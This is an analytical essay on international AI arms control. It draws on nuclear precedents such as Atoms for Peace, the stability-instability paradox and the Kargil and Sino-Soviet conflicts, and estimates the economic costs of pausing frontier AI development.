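In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that countries share nuclear materials and knowledge for peaceful uses through an international agency. That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made such sharing part of a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognizes their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

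The main benefit nuclear technology offered was electricity. World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements* lists 443 operable reactors. GRS, a German nuclear safety organization, counts 415 using the IAEA's database, which lists long-idle reactors in Japan and India separately. According to World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), reactors supplied 9% of the world's electricity in 2025, down from about 17% in the mid-1990s. Some countries have decided they can do without reactors, and Germany has closed all of its own.

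Governments also control the industry closely. France, Russia and China own the companies that run their reactors. Most American reactors belong to utilities with private shareholders, but building or running one requires a federal licence, and until 1964 American law barred private companies from owning the fissile material inside. IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) notes that 94% of the reactors begun in the past decade are of Chinese or Russian design, so the main exporters are states too.

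The bargain worked as well as it did partly because countries could get nuclear power without taking the most dangerous steps. The fuel in an ordinary power reactor cannot explode like a bomb. To get bomb material, a country has to enrich uranium much further, or reprocess used fuel to extract its plutonium. Both require special plants, which a country that buys its fuel abroad does not need. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and it now runs four power reactors.

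Not every country accepts that deal. Article IV does not mention enrichment, and Iran has long argued that its right to peaceful nuclear energy includes enrichment. A country that buys fuel also depends on its suppliers, which is one reason the IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) treats Atoms for Peace as a warning, because some of the technology and trained people it spread ended up in weapons programmes. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied. But more than 30 countries run power reactors and only nine have nuclear weapons. Many of the others never wanted the bomb, so Atoms for Peace can't explain all of this restraint, but most of the countries it helped clearly did not become nuclear powers.

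### How much of the economy depends on AI

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. About $1.3 trillion of this is for leases that have not started, some of which run for 30 years. The total slightly overstates AI commitments because it includes some items unrelated to data centres. A Bloomberg analysis reported in 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026) projects that the six largest cloud companies will spend more than $850 billion on AI in 2026 alone, 83% more than in 2025.

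AI use is growing more slowly than spending on it. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in December 2026. In a third-quarter Gallup survey, 16% of employees said they used it at work every day, and 53% said they used it at least a few times a year. The spending therefore reflects what companies expect from AI more than what the economy gets from it now.

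Estimates of AI's part in American growth vary. The bank ING attributes roughly a third of growth in 2026 to AI investment, according to ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, puts AI investment's contribution at about 1.3 percentage points in EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). But much of the equipment comes from abroad, and imports do not count as American output. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI investment and AI-related imports roughly offset each other in the third quarter. If companies stopped buying chips, American output would fall by much less than the amount they had been spending.

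The stock market is more exposed to AI. In *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, Bianco (2026) calculates that 41 AI-related companies make up nearly 49% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The list is generous because it includes eight electricity utilities. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) argues that rising share prices are also driving consumer spending, so a fall in AI shares could hurt shops and restaurants with no direct link to AI.

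### One building, many uses

AI has no equivalent of a separate enrichment plant. Amazon built a group of data centres called Project Rainier for Anthropic, which uses them both to train Claude and to run it for customers. The same chips can do either job, and a company can switch them from one to the other with software.

Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the United States and China may have a common interest in controlling AI that helps people make biological weapons, as the superpowers once did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But he considers the dual-use problem far worse than the nuclear one, because giving scientists wide access to such AI would probably bring enormous benefits, and forbidden work would be hard to spot. That would put this kind of AI in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone.

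Renting a model would be the closest equivalent to buying reactor fuel. A country could agree not to train frontier models and use another country's models over the internet, as the Emirates use foreign uranium. It would keep most of the economic benefit, and the supplier could withdraw access if the country broke its promise. But the country would depend on a rival for something its companies and perhaps its army used every day. Downloading the models would remove that dependence, but also the supplier's leverage, because a model does not run out as fuel does.

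### A pause would lose more

US share prices fell sharply on November 5, 2026, as investors reacted to the prospect of limits on AI. Two days earlier, Democrats had done well in the midterm elections, and voters in 10 states had decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, supporting some kind of restriction in all but one. *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 5.5%. The Nasdaq recovered about 1% the next day. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) put the loss at about $3 trillion, while *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (Nam, 2026) gave $2 trillion for technology shares.

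Nobody had yet halted AI development. A president who announced a real pause could expect a worse day in the stock market, and many of the people who lost money would be ordinary savers. The Bloomberg analysis of more than 70 pension funds found that about 44% of their investments in shares were in technology companies.

Lenders would lose as well, because data centres have to earn money to repay their debt. The Federal Reserve's latest financial stability report, as described in *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), estimates that companies borrowed more than $680 billion for advanced computing in 2026 up to October. Such borrowing made up about 31% of new investment-grade debt outside the financial sector, compared with less than 6% in 2023.

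Still, the voters who frightened the markets had just chosen restrictions. Their complaints were mostly about electricity bills, water and tax breaks, so the result is weak evidence about public support for limits on superintelligence. It does show that the industry's size creates opponents as well as defenders.

### An attack would reach more civilians

The nuclear sites that states bombed in peacetime supplied almost nothing to the wider economy. Iraq's Osirak reactor and the one in Syria did not generate electricity. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants but not its nuclear power station at Bushehr. Enrichment suited a treaty because it was separate from the rest of the economy, but that separation also made it a good target.

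A data centre that trains a frontier model may also run software for hospitals, banks and airlines. In October 2025 a software fault in Amazon's Virginia data centres disrupted banks, messaging apps and government services in several countries for much of a day. The disruption gives some idea of how far the effects of an attack could spread, though the fault involved neither AI nor sabotage. A government whose citizens had lost access to their bank accounts would find it hard to treat the attack as a limited warning about a research project.

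The laws of war forbid attacks on civilian property, but a building that serves both civilians and an army can be a lawful target if destroying it brings a definite military advantage. The attacker must also weigh that advantage against the expected harm to civilians. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions gives nuclear power stations special protection because of the radiation they could release. Data centres have no such protection, but the more an economy relies on them, the more civilian harm an attacker must take into account.

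### Companies have reasons and means to resist

Mueller, in the same collection, warns that the American government has limited influence over a powerful private sector, which is well placed to resist measures that reduce its efficiency. He is writing about protection against attack, but the point applies at least as strongly to limits on what companies may build. If Mueller is right that China's AI sector is more centrally controlled, China could more easily carry out a promise of restraint at home, though foreigners might still find it harder to check.

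In 2025, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million for candidates friendly to the AI industry. American AI companies also influence how threatening AI looks from abroad. Mueller advises the country leading the AI race not to exaggerate the technology's military potential, because fear could provoke an attack. But companies raise money by promising enormous changes, and he thinks they influence these expectations more than the government does.

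AI companies do not always resist limits, and their resistance does not always succeed. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed limits on their own industry, and the restrictions on data centres passed despite the industry's money. A company may welcome a limit that also binds its competitors, because it can then slow down without losing customers to them. It has far less reason to accept a limit that binds only companies in its own country.

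### What halting only frontier development would lose

Most proposals would stop much less than the whole industry. They would limit the largest training runs, or forbid AI research that AI systems carry out by themselves, and leave existing services alone. A rough estimate shows how much this matters. Let *S* be a year's spending on AI and *G* the amount that a year of better models would add to the economy. A halt idles a share *a* of computing, of which companies can switch a share *b* to other work, and it stops a share *d* of progress. The loss over one year is then

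a(1 − b)S + dG

The spending totals do not separate developing models from serving customers, so the shares below are invented. *S* is $850 billion, which probably overstates the value of a year's computing, because much of the spending buys equipment that lasts several years. *G* is $160 billion, or half a per cent of an American economy of roughly $32 trillion.

| What stops for a year | a | b | d | Loss | Share of the American economy |
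| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All AI, including services | 100% | 0% | 100% | $1,010 billion | 3.2% |
| All frontier development | 40% | 50% | 100% | $330 billion | 1.0% |
| Only the largest training runs | 10% | 80% | 50% | $97 billion | 0.3% |
| Only automated AI research | 5% | 80% | 25% | $49 billion | 0.2% |

On these assumptions, halting frontier development would cost about a third as much as halting everything, and the narrower limits would cost a tenth as much or less. One per cent of the economy is a lot of money, but the United States spends about three times as much on its armed forces every year, so a government that believed a halt would prevent a catastrophe could afford it.

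The stock market gives a very rough check on these estimates. If investors discount future profits at 5% a year, a fall of $3 trillion corresponds to losing $150 billion a year indefinitely. That falls between the estimates for halting the largest training runs and for halting all frontier development. But investors saw only a chance of limits, so they must have expected a larger loss if the limits came. They were also worried about data centres in general, not only those that train frontier models.

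The table leaves out two opposing effects. Companies are building many data centres because they expect future models to attract more customers, so a halt to development could also stop construction unrelated to training. But a halt would also free workers and materials for other uses. Baker points out that American investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that businesses in several regions cannot find construction workers.

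The estimate is most sensitive to *G*. If a year of better models were worth 2% of the economy instead of 0.5%, limiting the largest runs would cost about $340 billion and forbidding automated research about $170 billion. Someone who expects superintelligence soon should put *G* higher still. Narrow limits therefore reduce the loss from halting (*h* in the earlier model) much less for a government that expects AI to transform the economy than for one that sees AI as an ordinary industry, and only the former has much reason to race.

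The loss from a ban on automated research would also grow with time. The table is based on the assumption that a quarter of progress depends on such research, close to the share that Anthropic says Claude leads. Much of that work may still need people, in which case a ban on full automation would stop less than a quarter of progress today. If companies reorganize their research around AI, the same ban in two years might stop most of it. The loss would be smallest if the ban were agreed before anyone relied on automated research.

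### Chips as a shared stake

No country makes the best AI chips alone. American companies such as Nvidia design most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets and many kinds of factory equipment. The United States and China can therefore each damage the other's industry.

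In October 2025, China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, and President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Within weeks, both governments had suspended their measures for a year. This was mutual restraint, and neither side had to threaten violence to achieve it.

Supplying chips could also reward restraint, as supplying reactor fuel did. Mueller notes that rewards work best when the benefits are continuous but depend on good behaviour, and a regular supply of chips fits that description. If China's AI sector is a tenth the size of America's, limiting the largest training runs would cost it about $10 billion a year on the assumptions above, and halting all frontier development would cost about $33 billion. Nvidia's sales in China were about $17 billion in the year to January 2025. A supply on that scale might persuade China to limit its largest runs, but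 probably not to halt frontier development. Mueller also warns that sharing technology makes a rival more capable as well as less suspicious.

Dodge and Hochberg would use the same dependence to hold China back. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and access to computing abroad. They cite estimates that the advantage has a half-life of five to ten years, though they say Claude largely wrote that part of their article. They also describe smuggling and Chinese attempts to rent forbidden chips through cloud services, so the present controls do not block all access.

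Denying a government AI chips makes it harder to use them as leverage in bargaining. Once the government has lost access, it has no supply left to protect by behaving well, and it has a strong reason to build its own. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade makes states peaceful only as long as they expect it to continue. In 1941, Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. The American embargo that summer gave Japan a reason to attack before its reserves ran out.

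### Could entanglement prevent attacks?

Interdependence might protect AI projects too. When American shares fell in November 2026, the fall spread to Asia. Seoul's market fell steeply enough to trigger an automatic halt in trading, and the markets in Tokyo and Taipei dropped to more than 20% below their recent highs. A state that disabled a large part of the American AI sector would hurt many countries that had no quarrel with it, and possibly its own exporters.

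If the attacker bore a tenth of its victim's losses, shutting down all American AI for a year would cost it about $100 billion, and stopping only frontier development would cost it $33 billion. For China, whose economy is worth around $20 trillion, that is about 0.5% and 0.2% of the economy. Losses of that size might deter a government that was mildly worried about American AI, but probably not one that expected permanent domination. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were among each other's best customers.

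The risk of retaliation probably matters more. An attack that cut off hospitals and banks would make a military response more likely, and a government considering sabotage would know this. That is a welcome safeguard for Mazarr, who wants states to promise not to attack each other's AI, but a problem for MAIM, because a threat to wreck half of a rival's digital economy is harder to believe than one to wreck a research project. An attacker could reduce the risk of retaliation by interfering with a training run while leaving customers' services alone.

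## Does stability at the top encourage conflict below it?

A government that sabotages a single training run is betting that its rival won't respond with anything much worse. Nuclear strategists have argued since the 1960s about whether nuclear powers can safely take this sort of risk with each other. Some think nuclear weapons make small fights safer, because neither side will let one grow into a nuclear war. Others think the fear of nuclear war discourages small fights too.

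### The paradox and the case against it

In a 1965 essay, the political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote that "firm stability in the strategic nuclear balance tends to destabilize the conventional balance", an idea that became known as the stability–instability paradox. If both sides are sure that neither will start an all-out war, each can seize an island or arm a guerrilla movement without much fear of escalation.

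Robert Jervis restated the idea in 1984 but ended up doubting it. He concluded that a state starting a small fight could not be sure of keeping it under control (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021, *No paradox here?*). A leader who would never order a nuclear attack can still start a fight that ends in one. Thomas Schelling had earlier made a similar point about threats that "leave something to chance".

Suppose a border fight would gain a state 10. Without nuclear weapons, it has a 20% chance of growing into a major war that would do the state 100 units of harm. The expected loss is 20, so the state stays out. Now give both sides nuclear weapons, and suppose that escalation would mean a loss of 10,000. If *e* is the chance of escalation, the fight pays only if

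e < 10 / 10,000 = 0.1%

A leader who puts the chance at one in 10,000 expects to lose 1 and starts the fight. A leader who puts it at one in 100 expects to lose 100 and is more cautious than before either side had the bomb. Snyder and Jervis could both accept this arithmetic, because their disagreement was about the size of *e*.

*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that *e* varies between crises. It sorts them by whether either side has much to gain by using nuclear weapons first and by whether leaders can control how far the fighting goes.

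| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders cannot control it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little to gain by using nuclear weapons first | The paradox applies (India and China at Doklam, 2017) | Both sides risk an accidental war (Cuba, 1962) |
| Much to gain by using them first | One side may use them deliberately (Kargil, 1999) | The most dangerous combination (a possible crisis between the United States and North Korea) |

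Snyder's paradox applies only in the top left corner. Leaders have more control over escalation if they firmly command their own weapons, understand each other's red lines, can talk during a crisis, and are fighting far from anyone's nuclear forces.

### Two border wars

On March 2, 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. The Soviet Union had far more nuclear weapons than China, which had tested its first five years earlier. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) finds that nuclear weapons had little apparent influence on China's decision to attack, making it neither bolder nor more careful. The ambush is therefore weaker evidence for the paradox than it appears. Mao Zedong wanted to deter future Soviet aggression by showing that China would fight.

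Soviet leaders took the ambush as a sign of growing Chinese aggression. A larger battle followed on March 15, and the Soviet Union then began hinting at nuclear strikes, especially on China's nuclear facilities. China ignored the hints until late August, when the director of the CIA told reporters that Soviet officials had been asking foreign governments how they would react to such a strike. A few weeks later, China agreed to negotiate.

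The threats worked, but they also led Chinese leaders to begin to suspect, on little evidence, that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. By mid-October the leaders had fled Beijing. On October 18, less than eight months after an attack on a few border guards set off the crisis, China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that, as part of MAIM, a state could use mild sabotage to show a rival that it had gone too far. Mao's limited attack on the Soviet Union is a bad precedent for this, because he meant it as a warning and the Soviet Union took it as a provocation.

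The Kargil War began in May 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons. Pakistani troops and guerrillas crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, and occupied positions on the Indian side. India attacked them with ground troops and aircraft but ordered its forces not to cross the line, although this meant heavier casualties. India had invaded Pakistan with little hesitation in 1965 and 1971, before either country had nuclear weapons. By July 1999 Pakistan was close to defeat, and it withdrew under American pressure after more than 1,000 people had died.

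Pakistan could start this fight partly because India was unlikely to respond with a full invasion. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, Pakistan had threatened to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing badly, and Indian leaders believed it. India's national security adviser later said the government had been "95 percent sure" that its army would not need to cross the line, and that crossing it would have risked nuclear war. The danger of nuclear war protected Pakistan, so the case doesn't quite fit Snyder's account, in which states fight because that danger is low.

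Bailo and Goldsmith use the game theorist Robert Powell's model of this situation as their guide. In this model, a challenger that commits more force has a better chance of winning a limited war but also makes nuclear war more likely. That risk matters most to the side that cares less about the dispute. A weaker state that cares more can therefore start a small fight and count on its stronger opponent to hold back.

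Even India's reasons for holding back are disputed. Its army chief said the government wanted international support, while the political scientist Sumit Ganguly argued that Pakistan's bomb restrained India and that world opinion could not have done so. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence is not enough to settle the question.

India has since gone well beyond the limit it observed in 1999. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, it fired missiles at targets deep inside Pakistan, and the two countries exchanged strikes for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire.

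### What the statistics show

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, looked for the stability-instability paradox in data on disputes between pairs of states worldwide. When only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons, disputes and wars were more likely. When both had them, the odds of war fell sharply but the states took more risks in lesser disputes, as the paradox predicts.

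The pattern disappears in Bell and Miller's *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), which controlled for earlier conflict, among other changes. It found that two nuclear powers were not significantly less likely to fight a war, or significantly more or less aggressive at lower levels of conflict. It also notes that earlier work implied that nuclear pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Such an extreme figure probably reflects a shortage of cases more than the effect of nuclear weapons, because a regression can push the estimated odds of war close to zero for a group of states with almost no wars in the data. The same shortage weakens Bell and Miller's own result, because a study with few cases can easily miss a real effect.

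Figures published by Bailo and Goldsmith cover 44 pairs of nuclear states from 1954 to 2010. On a scale where zero means no dispute, these pairs averaged 0.25 a year, compared with 0.01 for pairs in which neither state had the bomb. But 25 of the 44 had no disputes at all, and multiplying each pair's average by its number of years shows that five pairs account for roughly 85% of the total: India and Pakistan, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), the United States and China, the Soviet Union and China, and the United States and Pakistan. Most of these five were hostile before both sides had nuclear weapons, so the higher average mostly shows that hostile states are more likely to build the bomb.

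Comparing these rivals with Tanzania and Turkey, or France and Britain, says little about what nuclear weapons did to them. Bailo and Goldsmith instead estimated what each rivalry would have looked like without the second country's bomb:

1. They took a rivalry, such as India and Pakistan before 1990, the year they count Pakistan as having become a nuclear power.
2. They found other pairs of states with a similar history of conflict.
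3. They combined those pairs, giving each a weight, so that together they matched the rivalry's earlier record as closely as possible.
4. They followed the combination after 1990 and compared it with what really happened.

India and Pakistan fought more than their artificial counterpart, but India and China did not, nor did the United States and North Korea. These results partly fit Powell's model, because Pakistan was the weaker state and cared more about Kashmir, while neither India nor China cared very much about their border. Under the model, North Korea should have followed Pakistan's pattern but didn't, though the data covered only a few years after its first nuclear test in 2006. The data also ended a decade before Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley in 2020, where at least 24 people were killed.

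The evidence is stronger for indirect conflict, in which nuclear powers avoid fighting each other directly. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier studies disagreed because they left it out. After adding it to the data, they found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. Nuclear weapons may not explain all of this relationship, since great powers with worldwide interests might have backed opposing sides in Angola or Afghanistan even without them. Still, indirect conflict is the closest precedent for rivalry over AI, much of which is covert or takes place in other countries.

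The historical record therefore supports a modest version of the paradox. Nuclear weapons neither reliably cause nor reliably prevent small wars. They may encourage a weaker, more determined state to start one, and they seem to lead rivals to compete indirectly.

### Does the nuclear stalemate make sabotage look safe?

Neither the United States nor China is likely to start a nuclear war over a damaged data centre. A government that is sure of this can treat sabotage as a limited act that will draw a limited response. In an earlier example, an attack on a rival's AI project was worth 20 to the attacker and a nuclear war would have been a loss of 5,000, so the attack was worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear war was below 0.4%. The more secure the nuclear stalemate seems, the easier it is to believe that the chance is below that level.

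MAIM depends on the nuclear stalemate leaving some room for lower-level conflict such as sabotage. If sabotage carried a serious risk of nuclear war, few governments would believe a threat to carry it out. But the stalemate also protects the victim when it retaliates in kind, so it could make a long exchange of sabotage look as safe as a single attack. In Root's model of the US–China race, adding repeated rounds made competition worse.

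Powell's model suggests that the state behind in AI would be more willing to start a limited conflict. A state that fears permanent domination cares more about the outcome than a leader that mainly wants to keep its advantage. The weaker state could damage the leader's AI projects and rely on the leader's fear of escalation to keep the response small, as Pakistan relied on India's in Kashmir.

Whether sabotage is safe depends on how well leaders could control what followed, and current conditions would make that difficult. Malicious software can spread far beyond its target. In 2017, Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya to harm Ukrainian companies. It crippled businesses around the world, including the shipping company Maersk, and caused about $10 billion in damage. Red lines for AI are also unclear, and communication is unreliable. After an American fighter shot down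 a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary.

By these standards, a crisis over AI sabotage would look more like Cuba in 1962 than Doklam in 2017. That should make governments careful, but only if they recognize it in advance. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* suggests that Pakistan might have been less willing to start the Kargil War if it had known that India's superiority in conventional forces would largely decide the result. A government that wrongly expected a controlled exchange of sabotage could likewise start a crisis it would otherwise have avoided.

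The history of cyber operations offers some reassurance. The United States, Russia and China have broken into one another's networks for decades without going to war over it. But most of those operations were spying, which governments have long tolerated. Destroying a rival's most valuable technology would be much less familiar.

### Does a red line permit everything below it?

MAIM could produce a paradox separate from the nuclear one. If states agree that an intelligence recursion would provoke sabotage, a government might conclude that nothing short of a recursion would. It could then steal models, restrict a rival's access to chips and build autonomous weapons, confident that none of this would start a serious conflict.

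The United States and China already do most of these things. In February 2024, American agencies said hackers working for the Chinese state had been inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. China makes similar accusations. In October 2025, its Ministry of State Security said the US National Security Agency had hacked the centre that keeps China's official time.

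The best-documented AI theft so far involved hardware and software designs. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023, he had copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while setting up a business in China.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is harder to classify. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This broke Anthropic's terms of service, but distillation does not require breaking into a computer or copying a model's weights, and companies commonly use it on their own models. American officials may interpret it as a state-backed attack even if the Chinese company doing it only sees a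 cheap way to catch up.

Export controls had stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips, but those companies could still rent the chips from data centres in other countries. The newest American measure, a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts much of this renting. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. A data centre in Malaysia can fall under the rule even if its owner has no connection with China apart from these customers.

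The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Another provision makes it harder for chip factories to show that chips from unapproved designers fall outside the controls.

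The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule calls the chips "super intelligence" technology, but says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing controls (BIS, 2026). The announcement does not accuse China of crossing a line or offer to lift the rule if China holds back. The rule is much closer to what deterrence theory calls denial than to punishment, because it makes Chinese progress harder whatever China's government decides.

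### What would have happened anyway?

Probably all of the present conflict between the United States and China would have happened without MAIM. By the time *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed MAIM in March 2025, the hackers had been in American infrastructure for years and Ding had taken Google's files. The first broad American controls on AI chips date from October 2022, and the 2026 rule extends them. Neither government has adopted MAIM as policy, so we cannot tell from their present rivalry what an accepted red line would encourage.

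The United States and China also have other reasons to develop military AI. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. China's 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligent" forms. Both countries wanted these weapons for a possible war over Taiwan, and would want them even if nobody had proposed a limit on superintelligence.

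The nuclear stalemate may have had more influence, since it was in place throughout, but it is hard to find a measure that depended on it. The United States has imposed export controls on countries with no nuclear weapons, and allies spy on one another. Companies distil a competitor's models because this is cheaper than doing all the work themselves.

If the two countries began openly disabling each other's frontier AI projects, and both governments treated it as routine, that would be better evidence that the paradox applies to AI, because they would be behaving much as Snyder predicted. There is no public sign that either country has disabled one of the other's projects.

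### A top level that may not be stable

Snyder's argument assumes stability at the top. Neither side wants a nuclear war because both would lose it, and this shared interest keeps smaller fights limited. A race to superintelligence, however, might have a winner. If a government thinks it could win, it wants to reach the top level, and nothing equivalent limits the smaller fights. On this view, the paradox would not hold under MAIM, because states could have conflict at the lower level without stability above it.

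An unstable top level would make states more careful lower down only if they dread escalation to the top. Jervis thought uncertainty about nuclear war had this effect. Suppose stealing a model is worth 5 to a state and carries a 1% chance of provoking an all-out race to superintelligence. If the state would lose 1,000 in the race, the expected loss is 10, and it leaves the model alone. If it thinks it is equally likely to gain or lose 1,000, the race is worth nothing on average, and it steals the model. A government that fears losing control of AI is closer to the first case, and one that mainly hopes to dominate its rival is closer to the second.

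Role-playing exercises offer some support for this worry. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game in which teams usually represent technology companies and governments, including those of the United States and China. Governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, and the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. The game shows that people making decisions for a losing side can move from competition to war, but it is weak evidence of how likely a real war is, because players risk nothing by starting an imaginary one.

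However, nuclear weapons would still exist under MAIM. If they continued to deter invasion and all-out war, they would limit how far a conflict over AI could escalate. That limit would disappear only if AI could defeat a rival's nuclear forces, or if leaders believed it could. Root's model represents this possibility with "wonder weapons" that arrive with AGI, and these also make the race less stable. Stability at the top is therefore weakest under MAIM in the situation its advocates fear most, when superintelligence can overcome nuclear deterrence.

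### Small moves that bring the line closer

The Soviet and Chinese armies could have fought along the Ussuri River throughout 1969 without changing how many cities either country could destroy. In AI, by contrast, much of the rivalry below the deterrence threshold changes how close each side is to crossing it.

Suppose the leading country is 12 months from an intelligence recursion and its rival is 24 months away:

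| What happens first | Leader reaches the line in | Rival reaches the line in | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| The rival steals each new model within three months | 12 months | 15 months | 3 months |
| Chip controls halve the rival's pace | 12 months | 48 months | 36 months |
| Sabotage sets the leader back six months | 18 months | 24 months | 6 months |

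Theft brings a second country close to the line and leaves the leader little time to spend on safety. Chip controls give the leader more time, but they leave the rival behind for three years instead of one, which gives it a stronger reason for a preventive attack. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly warns that the American approach as a whole could trigger conflict between the two countries. Only sabotage both delays the recursion and narrows the gap, which is part of why it appeals to a country that is behind. However, the table does not account for retaliation.

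As AI improves, so do the methods of lower-level conflict, such as hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. Hackers with better AI can steal more, and a state can use some of what they steal to build better AI.

Espionage also played a part in the nuclear rivalry. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and historians commonly estimate that espionage saved Soviet scientists a year or two. But stolen designs mattered less once both countries could destroy each other, because a better warhead would not have let either side win. No one has identified a similar point in AI, beyond which further progress stops mattering to a rival.

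Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks most of the danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what a rival's AI can do and may miscalculate. She argues that faster development could make the world more stable by ending this uncertainty sooner. This is reasonable if AGI leaves the two sides in a balance they both understand, but much less so if it gives one side a strategic monopoly. Faster development would also give each side less time to learn how the other interprets threats. Gerson thinks new nuclear powers need time to learn this, and China and the Soviet Union were still misreading each other five years after China's first test.

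## Can rivals hold a stable balance of AI capability?

Two nuclear powers can deter each other with arsenals of very different sizes, because each needs only enough weapons to do unbearable damage. If the danger in AI comes from how far one side is ahead, rivals would need to have similar capabilities, and a burst of progress in one country could end the balance within months.

### How many warheads are enough?

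The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 Russia had about 4,300 warheads in its military stockpile, the United States 3,700 and China 600. China had about a sixth as many as the United States, yet no American president could attack it and be sure of escaping retaliation.

Once a country has enough warheads to deter an attack, more add little, as the Pentagon's estimates of Soviet losses showed in the 1960s. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) set a much lower standard than McNamara did for how much damage is enough to deter. They think the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing even one major city to do so.

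Suppose a surprise attack destroyed 95% of a country's warheads. Russia would have 215 left and China 30, and either could still destroy many cities. A country that started with 20 would have one left, which a missile defence might stop. A smaller arsenal can therefore still deter a larger one, but only above a minimum size, and better American defences raise that minimum. This may be one reason why China is building more warheads. The Pentagon expects it to have over 1,000 by 2030.

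Cold War leaders understood this reasoning and still wanted equality. In 1969 President Nixon said he preferred the word "sufficiency" to "superiority" or "parity". The 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) allowed the Soviet Union about 2,360 missile launchers and the United States about 1,710, partly because the United States had more bombers and more warheads per missile. Senator Henry Jackson objected to the unequal totals, and Congress asked for equal limits in any later treaty. In 1974 the two governments agreed to limit each side to a combined total of 2,400 missiles and bombers, and the SALT II treaty of 1979 also set equal limits.

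Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, asked reporters in 1974, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" He later blamed the remark on fatigue and exasperation. Extra warheads had some military value because they could threaten the other side's silos. But much of the demand for parity came from worry about how allies, voters and rivals would interpret the totals. Leaders who believed a lead in AI could be decisive would have a better reason to insist on at least parity.

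### How a lead in time becomes a lead in capability

People usually describe the AI race in months, but the same number of months can mean a small gap or a huge one. Suppose AI capability doubles *g* times a year and one country is *L* years ahead. The leader is then more capable by a factor of

2^(gL)

| Lead | One doubling a year | Four doublings a year | Ten doublings a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
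| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 4 | 32 |
| 12 months | 2 | 16 | 1,024 |

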